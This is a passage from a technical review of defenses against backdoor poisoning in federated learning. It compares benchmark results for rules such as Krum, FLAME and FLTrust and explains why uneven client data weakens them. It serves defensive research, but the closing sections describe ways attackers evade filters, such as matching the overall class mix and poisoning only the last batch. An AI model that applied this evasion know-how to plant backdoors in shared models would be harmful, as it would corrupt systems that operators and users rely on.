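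On MNIST, uneven data badly weakened the rules that discard whole updates. The attack success rate (ASR) against FLAME rose from 6% to 40%, and the ASRs against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan more than doubled. Stronger attacks probably don't explain this, because the ASR against plain averaging fell from 91% to 76%. Averaged over all the defenses, however, the ASR rose from 63% to 90% for the fixed trigger and from 58% to 79% for the edge-case attack, while it fell from 59% to 36% for DBA.

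On CIFAR-10, uneven data barely changed the same rules' ASR but lowered their accuracy, by 20 points for Krum and 7 for FLAME. The losses were larger with FedSGD, where Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 74% to 52% and FLAME's from 75% to 52%. In the same comparison, the accuracy of norm clipping, which discards no client's update, rose from 71% to 75%. Uneven data therefore made these rules less accurate on CIFAR-10 and less secure on the other dataset, so a test on only one dataset would have missed one of these effects.

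FLTrust had the lowest attack success rate of any rule when MNIST was split unevenly across clients, at 14%, but its rate on CIFAR-10 was 45%, little better than clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute its strengths to the server's clean data, which came from the same distribution as the clients' data, but a real operator can't count on having such data.

A single attack that succeeds every time adds 14 points to an average over seven attacks, so FLAME's 20% on CIFAR-10 could mean that it weakened every attack to about 20%, or that it stopped most of them and failed completely against one. Some attacks also hardly worked against any defense, and including them in the averages makes every rule look safer. On uneven CIFAR-10, ASR averaged 2% over all the defenses for AlterMin and 5% for label flipping, compared with 79% for the fixed trigger.

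A damaged model can also have a low ASR. On unevenly split MNIST, FoolsGold had an ASR of 36% but an accuracy of 25%, so the model was close to useless. Similar damage may explain why plain averaging had a lower ASR than trimmed mean on evenly split CIFAR-10. Plain averaging's accuracy was ten points lower, which suggests that some of the scaled attacks disrupted the model so much that the backdoor stopped working.

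To rank the defenses, Zhang and colleagues combine both measures into one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+1-\text{ASR}$$

A perfect defense scores 2, and a model with normal accuracy and a backdoor that always works scores 1. With even data, FLAME, Multi-Krum, Krum and Bulyan scored about 1.8. With uneven data, the best rules were FLAME, FLTrust, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, at about 1.6, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defense exists for this case. Losing a tenth of the model's accuracy lowers the score as much as a ten-point rise in attack success rate, so an operator who cares more about one should look at the two numbers separately.

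The experiments used a lower learning rate for some defenses on uneven data, because strict filtering made training converge slowly. Differences between aggregation rules in the table may therefore partly reflect different learning rates.

### BackFed

Dao and colleagues used the random-sampling schedule described in the previous section. They split CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet α of 0.5, the same value FLPoison uses. They report each attack separately, which avoids the problem with averaging across attacks.

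The next table gives the average ASR in percent over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The "one scaled attack" column shows a single-shot attack, and the other columns show multi-shot attacks without scaling. The figures come from the July 2025 version.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, edge-case | CIFAR-10, A3FL | CIFAR-10, one scaled attack | FEMNIST, fixed trigger | FEMNIST, edge-case |
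|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 65.2 | 91.6 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 96.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 35.4 | 60.5 | – | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 85.6 | 93.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 49.8 | 26.4 | 88.5 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 23.3 | 99.4 | 96.5 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 93.8 |
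| FLAME | 84.2 | 58.0 | 99.6 | – | – | – |
| RLR | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |

Norm clipping and trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack almost completely but did little against the repeated, unscaled ones. Dao and colleagues explain that malicious clients poison only part of each training batch, so their unscaled updates differ only slightly from ordinary ones. Scaling makes the difference large enough for these rules to suppress.

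Several defenses had a higher ASR than plain averaging. One reason is that a rule can remove honest updates that would have diluted the backdoor. The server learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves towards the combined update, may be another. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the defenses that have one, and found that a higher rate makes a backdoor stronger during the attack but quicker to fade afterwards. The results for trimmed mean fit this pattern. Its ASR was 24 points higher than plain averaging's, but stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 under plain averaging. If plain averaging ran at 0.1 and trimmed mean moved the model all the way to the combined update, part of the gap is due to the learning rate rather than trimming.

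RLR lowers accuracy too much to be usable, even though it looks like the best defense in the table. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers, RLR reached 28% accuracy and FoolsGold 10%, compared with 75% for plain averaging. The median reached 54% and Krum 68%. Norm clipping, FLAME and Multi-Krum all stayed above 72%.

The FEMNIST results for the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) don't show whether any defense works against it, because its success rate was 0.2% even with plain averaging.

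Dao and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In their conference abstract, they repeat the general finding that several popular methods perform poorly under standardised settings and that some defenses severely reduce accuracy.

### Later tests

Lian and colleagues' study of split triggers, which used 875 training runs, also tested four aggregation defenses. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 9.4% with Multi-Krum, 20.6% with FLTrust, 27.7% with FLAME and 71.5% with clipping and noise. The defenses filtered updates from split and whole triggers about equally well, so their ranking probably doesn't depend on which kind the attackers used.

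Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from a trained model and then tries to remove the backdoor. After this repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was 23 points higher for a trigger split into pieces in the corners of the picture than for a whole trigger.

*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests FLTrust on network intrusion detection, a field where the earlier comparisons offer little evidence. It uses three traffic datasets, with six runs per setting, and the server's root dataset shares no examples with the clients' data. When the data were split very unevenly among clients (α = 0.1), the attack success rate (ASR) was 86% under FLTrust and 48% under RepGuard, an alternative rule that scores clients by how similar their models' internal representations are. The size of the trigger's change to the traffic data mattered more than the choice of rule. When the change was large, the ASR was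 about 95% whatever the defense.

In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models with their neighbours without a central server. *BackDFL* (2026) compares 13 defenses in this setting on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, with data distributed both evenly and unevenly across clients. Multi-Krum and FLAME still let a noticeable share of attacks succeed, especially in larger networks. When a client wrongly accepts a malicious update, the error spreads to its neighbours instead of being averaged out. These results don't carry over directly to systems with a server, but they suggest that a rule that works in one setting may not work in another.

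### Why FLAME's results differ so much

In BackFed's test of the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME's filter rejected were malicious, although malicious updates made up about 15% of all updates in rounds that had any. The filter caught 11.5% of the malicious updates. These figures imply that FLAME rejected about four of the ten updates in a typical round and that an honest client was about four times as likely to be rejected as a malicious one. Removing four honest updates raises a lone attacker's weight from one tenth to one sixth, which explains how FLAME could do worse than plain averaging.

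The same thing happened in the seven-client example. Clipping and noise probably couldn't compensate much, because the attackers in BackFed didn't scale up their updates and FLAME's usual noise is small.

Client sampling probably accounts for part of the difference between the studies. In BackFed, FLAME works with a new group of ten clients each round, and six are enough to form a cluster, so which clients look typical depends heavily on who was sampled. In FLPoison, the same clients take part in every round, so the majority is stable.

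The number of malicious updates also differs. BackFed's ten malicious clients send about 300 updates over 300 rounds, compared with about 80 over 200 rounds in the random-sampling runs by Lian and colleagues. Two or more attackers take part in about 26% of BackFed's rounds, compared with 5% of theirs. FLAME's lower ASR in their study may be due as much to these weaker attacks as to better filtering.

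Differences in implementation are another possible cause, because the FLAME paper doesn't make clear whether the server compares updates or complete models. FedMAST's designers, whose method detects and contains backdoors, had to make similar choices in their code for another defense study. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) lists the settings for its version of FLAME, including a minimum cluster size of just over half the clients and noise of 0.001 times the median update length. Few comparisons can be checked without such details.

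These causes can't be separated using the published numbers. Separating them would require running one implementation of FLAME against one attack and changing only the sampling, then only the number of attackers. Until someone does this, neither 20% nor 84% is a good estimate of how FLAME would perform in a new system, but the 84% is more relevant to an operator who samples a few clients per round, because BackFed's schedule is closer to that case.

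FLAME also did better on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10 by one measure, catching 69% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger. But only 13.5% of the updates it rejected were malicious, compared with about 10% of all updates, so it did only slightly better than rejecting updates at random. It caught 7% of the malicious updates in the edge-case attack.

### Why Krum and Multi-Krum look better in some tests

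Backdoor attacks against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 had a similar attack success rate (ASR) in three studies, even though the studies differed widely in sampling and in the share of attackers. The rate was 8% in FLPoison, 12% in BackFed with a fixed trigger, and 9% in the study by Lian and colleagues.

BackFed gave Multi-Krum the true number of malicious updates in each round, and Multi-Krum rejected exactly that many. It picked the right ones 83% of the time. A server that instead rejected one update every round would let a third of the malicious updates through, even if it always ranked them as the most suspicious, because several often arrive in the same round. With the same perfect ranking, rejecting three per round would catch nearly all of them but would also discard about 22% of honest updates.

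Like BackFed, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* sets Multi-Krum's $f$ to the number of malicious clients configured for the run, and the server keeps the five updates with the best scores. Multi-Krum therefore starts with an advantage over rules such as FLAME, which don't use the number of attackers.

Even when given the true number of malicious clients, Multi-Krum did much worse on handwriting than on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, where clients are real writers, only 26% of the updates it rejected in fixed-trigger runs were malicious. For the edge-case attack the figure was 2%, well below the 10% that random rejection would achieve, so the malicious updates looked more typical than the honest ones. FLPoison also reports a poor result for Multi-Krum on handwriting, with an ASR of 55% on MNIST data split unevenly among clients. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a defense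 will work on other data. DeepSight, which groups clients by how their models behave, did better on handwriting in BackFed, catching 94% of fixed-trigger updates on FEMNIST but only 10% on CIFAR-10.

In BackFed, Krum kept the attack success rate (ASR) of repeated fixed-trigger attacks at 5% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on FEMNIST, but the ASR of the edge-case attack on FEMNIST reached 97%. Krum's success therefore depends on the attack as well as on the data. An average over attacks, such as FLPoison's 46% on uneven MNIST, does not show such extremes.

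The scaled attack's results against Krum are harder to explain. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of the time on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues suggest that scaled updates lie far from honest ones but close to each other, which gives them good scores. Under Krum's standard formula, with ten updates and $f=3$, each score covers five neighbours, so this would require six malicious updates in the same round. Trimmed mean could hardly have withstood such a majority, yet its ASR was 0.8%. The real cause may be the number of neighbours the code counts. It is safe to conclude only that Krum can fail badly against scaled updates.

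### The effects of attacker share and local training

Zhang and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 24 malicious clients among 50 on MNIST, and averaged the results over both training algorithms and both data splits. As the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%, the attack success rate increased by 4 to 37 percentage points, depending on the attack. The increase was largest for the fixed trigger and DBA, and small for the edge-case attack.

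Of the four defenses tested this way, FLAME kept the lowest attack success rate, followed by Krum. FLTrust and DnC, a filter that looks for outliers along the main direction in which updates vary, deteriorated the most. FLTrust's result is unexpected because, in theory, it doesn't need an honest majority. But it gives some weight to each malicious client whose update points partly in the direction of the server's own update, so their influence can still add up as their number grows.

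More local training made most filters less effective on uneven MNIST. When clients trained for five epochs instead of sending one gradient, the average ASR changed as follows:

| Rule | One gradient | Five local epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 39.0% | 45.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 44.4% | 54.6% |
| Bulyan | 22.1% | 58.7% |
| FLAME | 30.3% | 40.3% |
| FLTrust | 20.4% | 13.8% |

With CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among clients, the change was less than three points for each of these rules. Zhang and colleagues found no general trend across all the defenses. Tests that use FedSGD may still overstate how well a filter will work with FedAvg, because more local training lets both honest and malicious clients move further from the shared model.

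### Optimised triggers defeat every filter

IBA, which trains a small network to generate its triggers, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on CIFAR-10 against every defense in BackFed except RLR, where the ASR was 61%. Multi-Krum rejected 82% of IBA's malicious updates, but the ASR was still 100%.

BackdoorIndicator, a detector that plants a test task in the shared model to expose backdoored updates, rejected 99% of the malicious updates, so the attackers had almost no influence on the model. It also rejected 99% of honest updates in rounds without attackers. IBA's optimised triggers still worked every time, which is consistent with the high attack success rate that such triggers reached before any attack.

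A3FL depends more on the malicious updates. Its ASR was 97% with plain averaging but 32% with Krum, 61% with Multi-Krum and 17% with BackdoorIndicator. Testers who use only one optimised attack could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which one they choose.

### What holds across the comparisons

The results in the table are for uneven data unless otherwise noted. In "repeated attacks", malicious clients take part in many rounds without scaling their updates.

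| Rule | Best-supported finding | Conflicts and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Stops a single scaled attack, does little against repeated attacks and costs little accuracy | ASR against repeated attacks ranges from 47% to 94%, excluding DBA and IBA |
| Trimmed mean | Stops a single scaled attack but not repeated ones | Its ASR was higher than plain averaging's in BackFed and on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison, but lower on MNIST |
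| Median | Gives little protection on CIFAR-10 | A scaled attack reached 50% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on FEMNIST |
| Geometric median | Gives little protection against repeated attacks | A scaled attack reached 23% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on FEMNIST |
| Krum | Keeps the ASR of fixed triggers low on CIFAR-10 but reduces accuracy | Fails against edge-case attacks on FEMNIST, and against a scaled attack on CIFAR-10 but not on FEMNIST |
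| Multi-Krum | ASR of 3% to 12% on CIFAR-10 in three studies, leaving out edge-case and optimised attacks in BackFed | Much weaker on handwriting, and BackFed gave it the true number of attackers |
| Bulyan | ASR of 13% on CIFAR-10 but 59% on MNIST | Only FLPoison provides figures |
| FLTrust | Lower ASR than clipping in both studies that tested the two together | ASR ranges from 14% to about 95%, and BackFed leaves it out because it assumes the server has no clean data |
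| FLAME | No consistent result | ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 20% in FLPoison, but in BackFed it was 84% against a fixed trigger and almost 100% against optimised triggers. Uneven data raised it from 6% to 40% on MNIST |
| RLR | Low ASR, but accuracy too poor for practical use | Only BackFed provides figures |
| FoolsGold | Very low accuracy in both benchmarks | Failed to run on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison |

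## Why settings tuned on even data fail on uneven data

In FLPoison, uneven data made several filtering rules less secure on MNIST and less accurate on CIFAR-10. Both effects can come from the setting in each rule that determines, directly or indirectly, how far an update may differ from the others before the server limits or discards it. When data are even, honest updates differ little, so a single value can keep attackers out and let honest clients through, but on uneven data there may be no such value.

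### Honest spread against backdoor shift

An honest client's update is the sum of three parts:

$$\Delta_i = g + h_i + e_i$$

Here $g$ is the direction that all honest clients share, $h_i$ is the part that comes from whatever is unusual about client $i$'s data, and $e_i$ is random noise from training. A malicious client adds a small backdoor shift $b$:

$$\Delta_j = g + h_j + e_j + b$$

In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of how data affect federated training, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) also distinguish noise within a client from differences between clients. They link the noise to features such as many classes or ambiguous examples, and the differences to skewed labels, very small local datasets and different groups of users.

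Suppose the server knows the backdoor's direction, which a real server doesn't, and measures every update along it. Each measurement contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a backdoor adds 4. The measurement also has a client-specific part, which is normally distributed across clients with a standard deviation of $s$. If $s=0$, a cut-off of 2, halfway between clean and backdoored updates, works well. The table shows what happens as $s$ grows.

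| $s$ | Honest updates rejected, cut-off at 2 | Malicious updates accepted, cut-off at 2 | Cut-off that rejects only 2.3% of honest updates | Malicious updates accepted at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 4.5 | 58% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% | 6.3 | 77% |

At $s=3$, the old cut-off rejects about a quarter of honest updates and admits about a quarter of malicious ones. Raising it to protect honest clients admits 77% of malicious updates, while lowering it enough to admit only 2.3% of malicious updates would reject 77% of honest ones.

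The client-specific part also does more lasting harm than noise, because it stays roughly the same from round to round. With $s=0$, every honest client loses about one round in 44. With $s=3$, a client whose own part is 4 loses 98% of its rounds, and about 9% of honest clients have one at least that large. Averaging each client's updates over 16 rounds would cut the total standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 if $s=0$, but only from 3.16 to 3.01 if $s=3$. Larger training batches also reduce only the noise, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi note in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020).

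A server that doesn't know the backdoor's direction has to judge updates by something like their total distance from the average. Lyu and colleagues describe uneven data as spreading honest updates outwards in all directions, while a backdoor moves malicious ones in a single direction, until the two groups overlap. Suppose every update contains noise of length 1, and malicious updates also contain a backdoor component of length 4 at right angles to the noise. Honest updates then lie at a distance of 1 from the average and malicious ones at 4.1. If each client's data also adds its own component of length 10, at right angles to the others, the distances become 10.0 and 10.8, and a modest variation between honest clients would hide the difference.

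An attacker can do better still by training on an ordinary mix of data, which makes its client-specific part close to zero. Its distance is then 4.1 again, and it looks more typical than the honest clients. This may be why FLAME rejected honest clients more often than malicious ones in BackFed.

### What goes wrong with each setting

Where possible, the examples below use the same lengths: 1 for the shared direction, 0.5 for noise, 1 for the backdoor, and 0 (even data) or 2 (uneven data) for the client-specific part. All the parts are at right angles to each other.

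Krum's guarantee depends on $f$, the number of malicious clients it is set to tolerate. With ten clients per round, the guarantee holds only if the true gradient is more than 4.8 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it for $f=1$, or 9.1 times for $f=3$. If that distance is a tenth of the gradient's length on even data, the guarantee holds for both settings. If uneven data double the distance, it fails for $f=3$ and only just holds for $f=1$, so an operator who chose a high $f$ for safety loses the guarantee first.

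Sometimes no value of $f$ helps, because no client is representative. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, nearly half of the clients hold +1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 clients, no attackers and classes of very unequal size. Dividing the data unevenly left plain averaging at 98.8% accuracy, but Krum fell from 98.0% to 89.9%, the geometric median from 98.6% to 82.6% and the median from 97.7% to 80.4%. They say the models trained with these last three rules had learned only the two or three largest classes.

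**The trim fraction.** Suppose only two of ten honest clients hold a certain class, and both raise a weight by 1 while the other eight leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.2. Trimming one value at each end reduces it to 0.125, and trimming two reduces it to 0. On even data, all ten clients would have moved the weight by about the same amount, so trimming would have barely changed the average. The trim fraction must be smaller than the share of clients that hold the class to keep the class, but at least the share of attackers to meet the rule's guarantee. No trim fraction meets both conditions unless the clients that hold the class outnumber the attackers.

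Honest updates have a length of 1.12 on even data and 2.29 on uneven data. A clipping bound of 1.2 doesn't change honest updates on even data but shrinks those on uneven data by almost half, so the model moves only about half as far in the shared direction each round. Raising the bound to 2.3 restores the speed but lets attackers send updates nearly twice as long. Karimireddy and colleagues met the same problem with centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point instead of its length. The right limit depends on how much honest updates differ, and Karimireddy and colleagues left open how to set it automatically.

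FLAME looks for a dense group of more than half the clients, based on the angles between their updates. The table covers the case where the server compares updates and attackers train on an ordinary mix of data.

| Typical angle | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Between two honest updates | 37° | 79° |
| Between an honest and a malicious update | 53° | 73° |
| Between two malicious updates | 27° | 27° |

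Honest clients are closer to one another than to an attacker when data is even, but closer to the attacker when it is uneven. A cluster that meets the minimum size is then likely to form around the malicious updates. Raising the minimum would bring more honest clients into the cluster, but it would also reduce the number of attackers that could be excluded. FLAME also scales its noise to the median update length, which doubles here, so the same $\lambda$ adds twice as much noise while the component the updates share does not grow.

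**RLR's vote threshold.** Suppose the shared direction raises a weight by 1, and on that weight the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the client-specific part has a standard deviation of 2. Then 98% of honest clients raise the weight on even data, but only 69% do on uneven data. With ten clients and $\theta=4$, the server reverses the update to a weight unless at least seven clients agree on its direction. This almost never happens to such a weight on even data, but it happens 37% of the time on uneven data, well above the 25% that RLR's convergence proof allows. Lowering $\theta$ to 2 would cut this to 12%, but two attackers could then meet the threshold by themselves on any weight that honest clients leave unchanged.

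Suppose there are ten classes, learning each one moves the model one unit in its own direction, and FLTrust's root dataset lacks two of them. If every client holds all ten classes, each client's update has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the server's update. Every client gets the same weight, and their updates still teach the model the two missing classes, so a test on even data would not reveal that the root dataset lacks them.

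When each client holds only two classes, its trust score is 0.5 if the root dataset covers both, 0.25 if it covers one and 0 if it covers neither. An attacker who trains on two covered classes and adds a backdoor of length 1 scores 0.41, more than an honest client with one class missing from the root dataset. In a real network, learning one class also affects the others, so the scores would be less regular and some could be negative, in which case FLTrust sets them to zero.

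### Limits that no setting can overcome

A better rule can reduce these errors but can't remove them in general, because the server can't tell an attacker from an honest client with rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit that follows from this. Let $\delta$ be the share of malicious clients and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their common average, $\nabla f$. For any training algorithm, there are honest clients and attackers for which the final model satisfies

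$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\ \ge\ C\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

for some constant $C$. At the best model for the honest clients, the left side would be zero, so training stops short of it. More rounds don't help. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this error floor, and doubling the spread quadruples it. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some rules reach the floor, up to a constant, so the bound is not just pessimistic.

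In the simple *mimic* attack, every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client, so the server has no false update to detect. When 5 of 25 clients were malicious on uneven MNIST, accuracy was 93% with plain averaging, 79% with the geometric median, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum. On even data, accuracy stayed above 90% with all four methods.

The floor can disappear if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because their gradients then all shrink to zero at the same point, and so does the spread between them. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best model in this case, provided the spread is always small enough relative to the average gradient.

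Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, separate these two kinds of spread. They assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their average is at most

$$G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

$G$ measures disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B$ measures disagreement that grows with the gradient. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

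$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

This limit, the *breakdown point*, is the familiar one half when $B=0$, but falls to a third when $B^2=1$ and a quarter when $B^2=2$. Below the breakdown point, the loss still exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

in the worst case, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, this floor is four times as high at $B^2=6$ as at $B=0$, and it becomes infinite at $B^2=8$.

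The proof uses three groups of clients. One small group has a loss with its minimum at some point $z$, another group of the same size has an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0, and the remaining clients have a nearly flat loss with its minimum at 0. Either small group could be the attackers. The best model lies towards $z$ if the group at 0 is malicious, but at 0 if the group at $z$ is malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever model it produces is wrong in at least one. The flatter the majority's losses are, the less they help the server choose between the two models.

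In an experiment on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and added one to nine attackers who reversed their gradients. They tested Krum, the median, trimmed mean and the geometric median, each applied after averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients.

Their positive result requires $\kappa B^2<1$, where $\kappa$ is the coefficient that bounds a rule's error relative to the honest spread. In the seven-client example, the honest spread is 0.32 times the squared length of the honest average, so $B^2=0.32$. With Multi-Krum's bound of 3.3 for $\kappa$, the product is 1.06, just too high for the guarantee to apply. Without the minority client, the product would be about 0.07. The proof also allows training to slow by a factor of $1-\kappa B^2$. Allouah and colleagues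 observed such slowing in practice, so slow progress can be an early sign of trouble.

### When the plain average does better

The floors above assume attackers who can send anything. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker attacker who gives training examples false labels but otherwise follows the protocol. For example, an email user might mark spam as legitimate. Such a client's gradient can't be arbitrarily far from the honest average. If the distance is at most $A$ and a share $\delta$ of clients are poisoned, the plain average is off by at most $\delta A$.

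A robust rule can do worse than plain averaging even if it removes the attacker. Suppose one of ten clients is poisoned and its update lies at a distance of 2 from the honest average. Plain averaging is then off by 0.2. A filter that removes both the attacker and an honest client at a distance of 3 is off by 0.375. If that honest client were at a distance of only 0.1, as it might be on even data, the filter would be off by about 0.01.

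Peng and colleagues proved that when clients' data are uneven enough, the plain average has a better error bound than trimmed mean and other leading robust rules. No method can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor, whatever the share of poisoned clients. Their experiments, with 10% of clients poisoned, were consistent with this.

Like the earlier guarantees, these results concern the loss on honest clients' data, not the ASR. A backdoor may therefore fail despite an error floor above zero, or succeed even when training reaches the best model for honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors and call them an open problem. Their exception for large models offers little reassurance about backdoors, since a model large enough to fit every honest client's data is probably also large enough to learn a backdoor.

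The result on plain averaging is the easiest to misuse because it doesn't cover attackers who scale up their updates. It also excludes artificial triggers, since Peng and colleagues assume that poisoned clients leave the inputs unchanged. Edge-case attacks that only mislabel natural pictures come closer to their assumptions, but in BackFed such an attack still often succeeded against plain averaging.

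The difficulty of telling honest clients from attackers does carry over. If an aggregation rule uses only the clients' updates, and an honest client's update could equally have come from an attacker, any filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also reject that client.

### Tests that vary the unevenness

Lyu and colleagues tested five existing defenses on five kinds of uneven data. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to nine defenses and partly different attacks. In both papers, each round used 10 clients sampled at random from 100, and 20% of clients were malicious. The table shows average attack success rates (ASR) on CIFAR-10 in percent. Results labeled "four attacks" come from the earlier paper, and those labeled "five attacks" come from the later one.

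| Rule | Even data | Dirichlet split | Class-probability split | Two classes per client | Noise added to examples | Different amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, four attacks | 1.4 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 21.1 |
| FLTrust, five attacks | 6.9 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 15.2 |
| FLAME, four attacks | 2.4 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| FLAME, five attacks | 5.6 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 10.8 | 21.0 |

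Every kind of unevenness raised the average ASR. Giving each client only two classes or giving clients different amounts of data raised it most. The class-probability split, the only kind used in the original FLTrust and FLAME papers, raised it little. This ranking depends partly on how extreme each split was, and the class-probability split was mild.

Some defenses failed much more severely than the averages show. Neurotoxin's attack success rate (ASR) against FLAME rose from 7% on even data to 52% when clients had two classes each. The ASR of a scaled attack against FLTrust rose from 1% to 48% when clients had different amounts of data. The paper doesn't explain this second increase, which is surprising because FLTrust rescales every update to the same length.

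On the tweets of Sentiment140, an edge-case attack succeeded against FLTrust 85% of the time with a Dirichlet split, compared with 6% on even data. Descriptions of splits also need checking. The stated default for one split is two classes per client, but Sentiment140 has only two classes, so this should not have restricted any client's data. A fixed-trigger attack's success rate against FLTrust still rose from 3% to 51%.

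Most of the other increases were modest, and some may not come from the backdoor. On uneven CIFAR-10, models that were not attacked had an accuracy of about 65%. If such a model spreads its mistakes evenly, it assigns about 4% of pictures from other classes to the target class. Both papers report an ASR below 1.5% for their own defenses, less than these ordinary mistakes would produce, so small differences in their figures deserve little weight. Lyu and colleagues also found that the ASR without their defenses rose as the data became more uneven, so part of the increase may come from more effective attacks rather than failing filters.

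Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, show both kinds of error in a single setting. They tested a fixed trigger on a mildly uneven split of CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious:

| Rule | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98% | 86% |
| Krum | 1% | 44% |
| Multi-Krum | 56% | 79% |
| RLR | 70% | 80% |
| FLTrust | 89% | 78% |
| FLAME | 93% | 78% |

Krum blocked the backdoor but halved the model's accuracy, while the other rules kept most of the accuracy but didn't block the backdoor. RLR did the opposite in BackFed, where it had a low ASR and unusable accuracy. A different threshold could explain this. When Yan and colleagues made the data more uneven, most of these defenses got worse on both accuracy and ASR.

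In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) varied how unevenly the data was split among clients on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. Their parameter α is the share of a class that goes to one group of clients, so a larger α means more uneven data, unlike with the Dirichlet α. With a fixed trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) against Multi-Krum was already 100% at α = 0.1 and stayed there up to 0.7. Against FLAME, it was between 96% and 100% throughout.

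These figures can't show that unevenness caused the failure, because the ASR was already at or near its maximum. The number of attackers is a more likely cause. Of the 100 clients, 45 were malicious, and the server sampled ten per round, so attackers outnumbered honest clients in about a quarter of rounds. No cluster size can compensate for this. Ali and colleagues make the same criticism of rules that trust the largest group.

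One version of the paper's own defense, which uses held-out data from the same task, kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 2% or less, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 9% as α rose from 0.5 to 0.7. A second version, which uses held-out data from a different task, lost accuracy and also let the backdoor in, with an accuracy of 54% and an ASR of 45% at α = 0.7. At α = 0.9, even the model trained with plain averaging had an accuracy of 6%, so its ASR of 0% does not show that it was safe from the backdoor.

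### When uneven data hinder the attacker

Uneven data can also weaken attacks. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) varied the number of classes per client on FEMNIST, Sentiment140 and CIFAR-10, with half of each round's clients malicious and no defense. They ran each setting ten times, giving the malicious clients different data each time. As the data became more uneven, the median ASR fell sharply and the results varied more. They attribute this to clients with few classes overfitting to those classes, which drowns out the trigger. The same effect may explain why uneven data lowered the average ASR against plain averaging on MNIST in FLPoison.

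In the simple model, these attackers are stuck with a client-specific part of their own that interferes with the backdoor. Zawad and colleagues found that attackers can largely avoid the problem in two ways:

- **Choosing their data.** Attacks worked better when the malicious clients' mix of classes resembled the overall mix. In one test, the researchers misled attackers about that mix. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 84% when the attackers had the true mix and 18% when theirs was furthest from it. On FEMNIST, it fell from 91% to 24%.
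- **Poisoning late.** Attackers usually spread poisoned examples over all of a client's training batches. Putting them only in the last batch made the attack less sensitive to uneven data, even though the poisoned examples then made up just 0.2% of all training data.

Uneven data also helped attackers hide. Zawad and colleagues compared the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous shared model. As the data became more uneven, honest clients' last layers became less similar to the shared model's, until some were less similar than the malicious clients' were.

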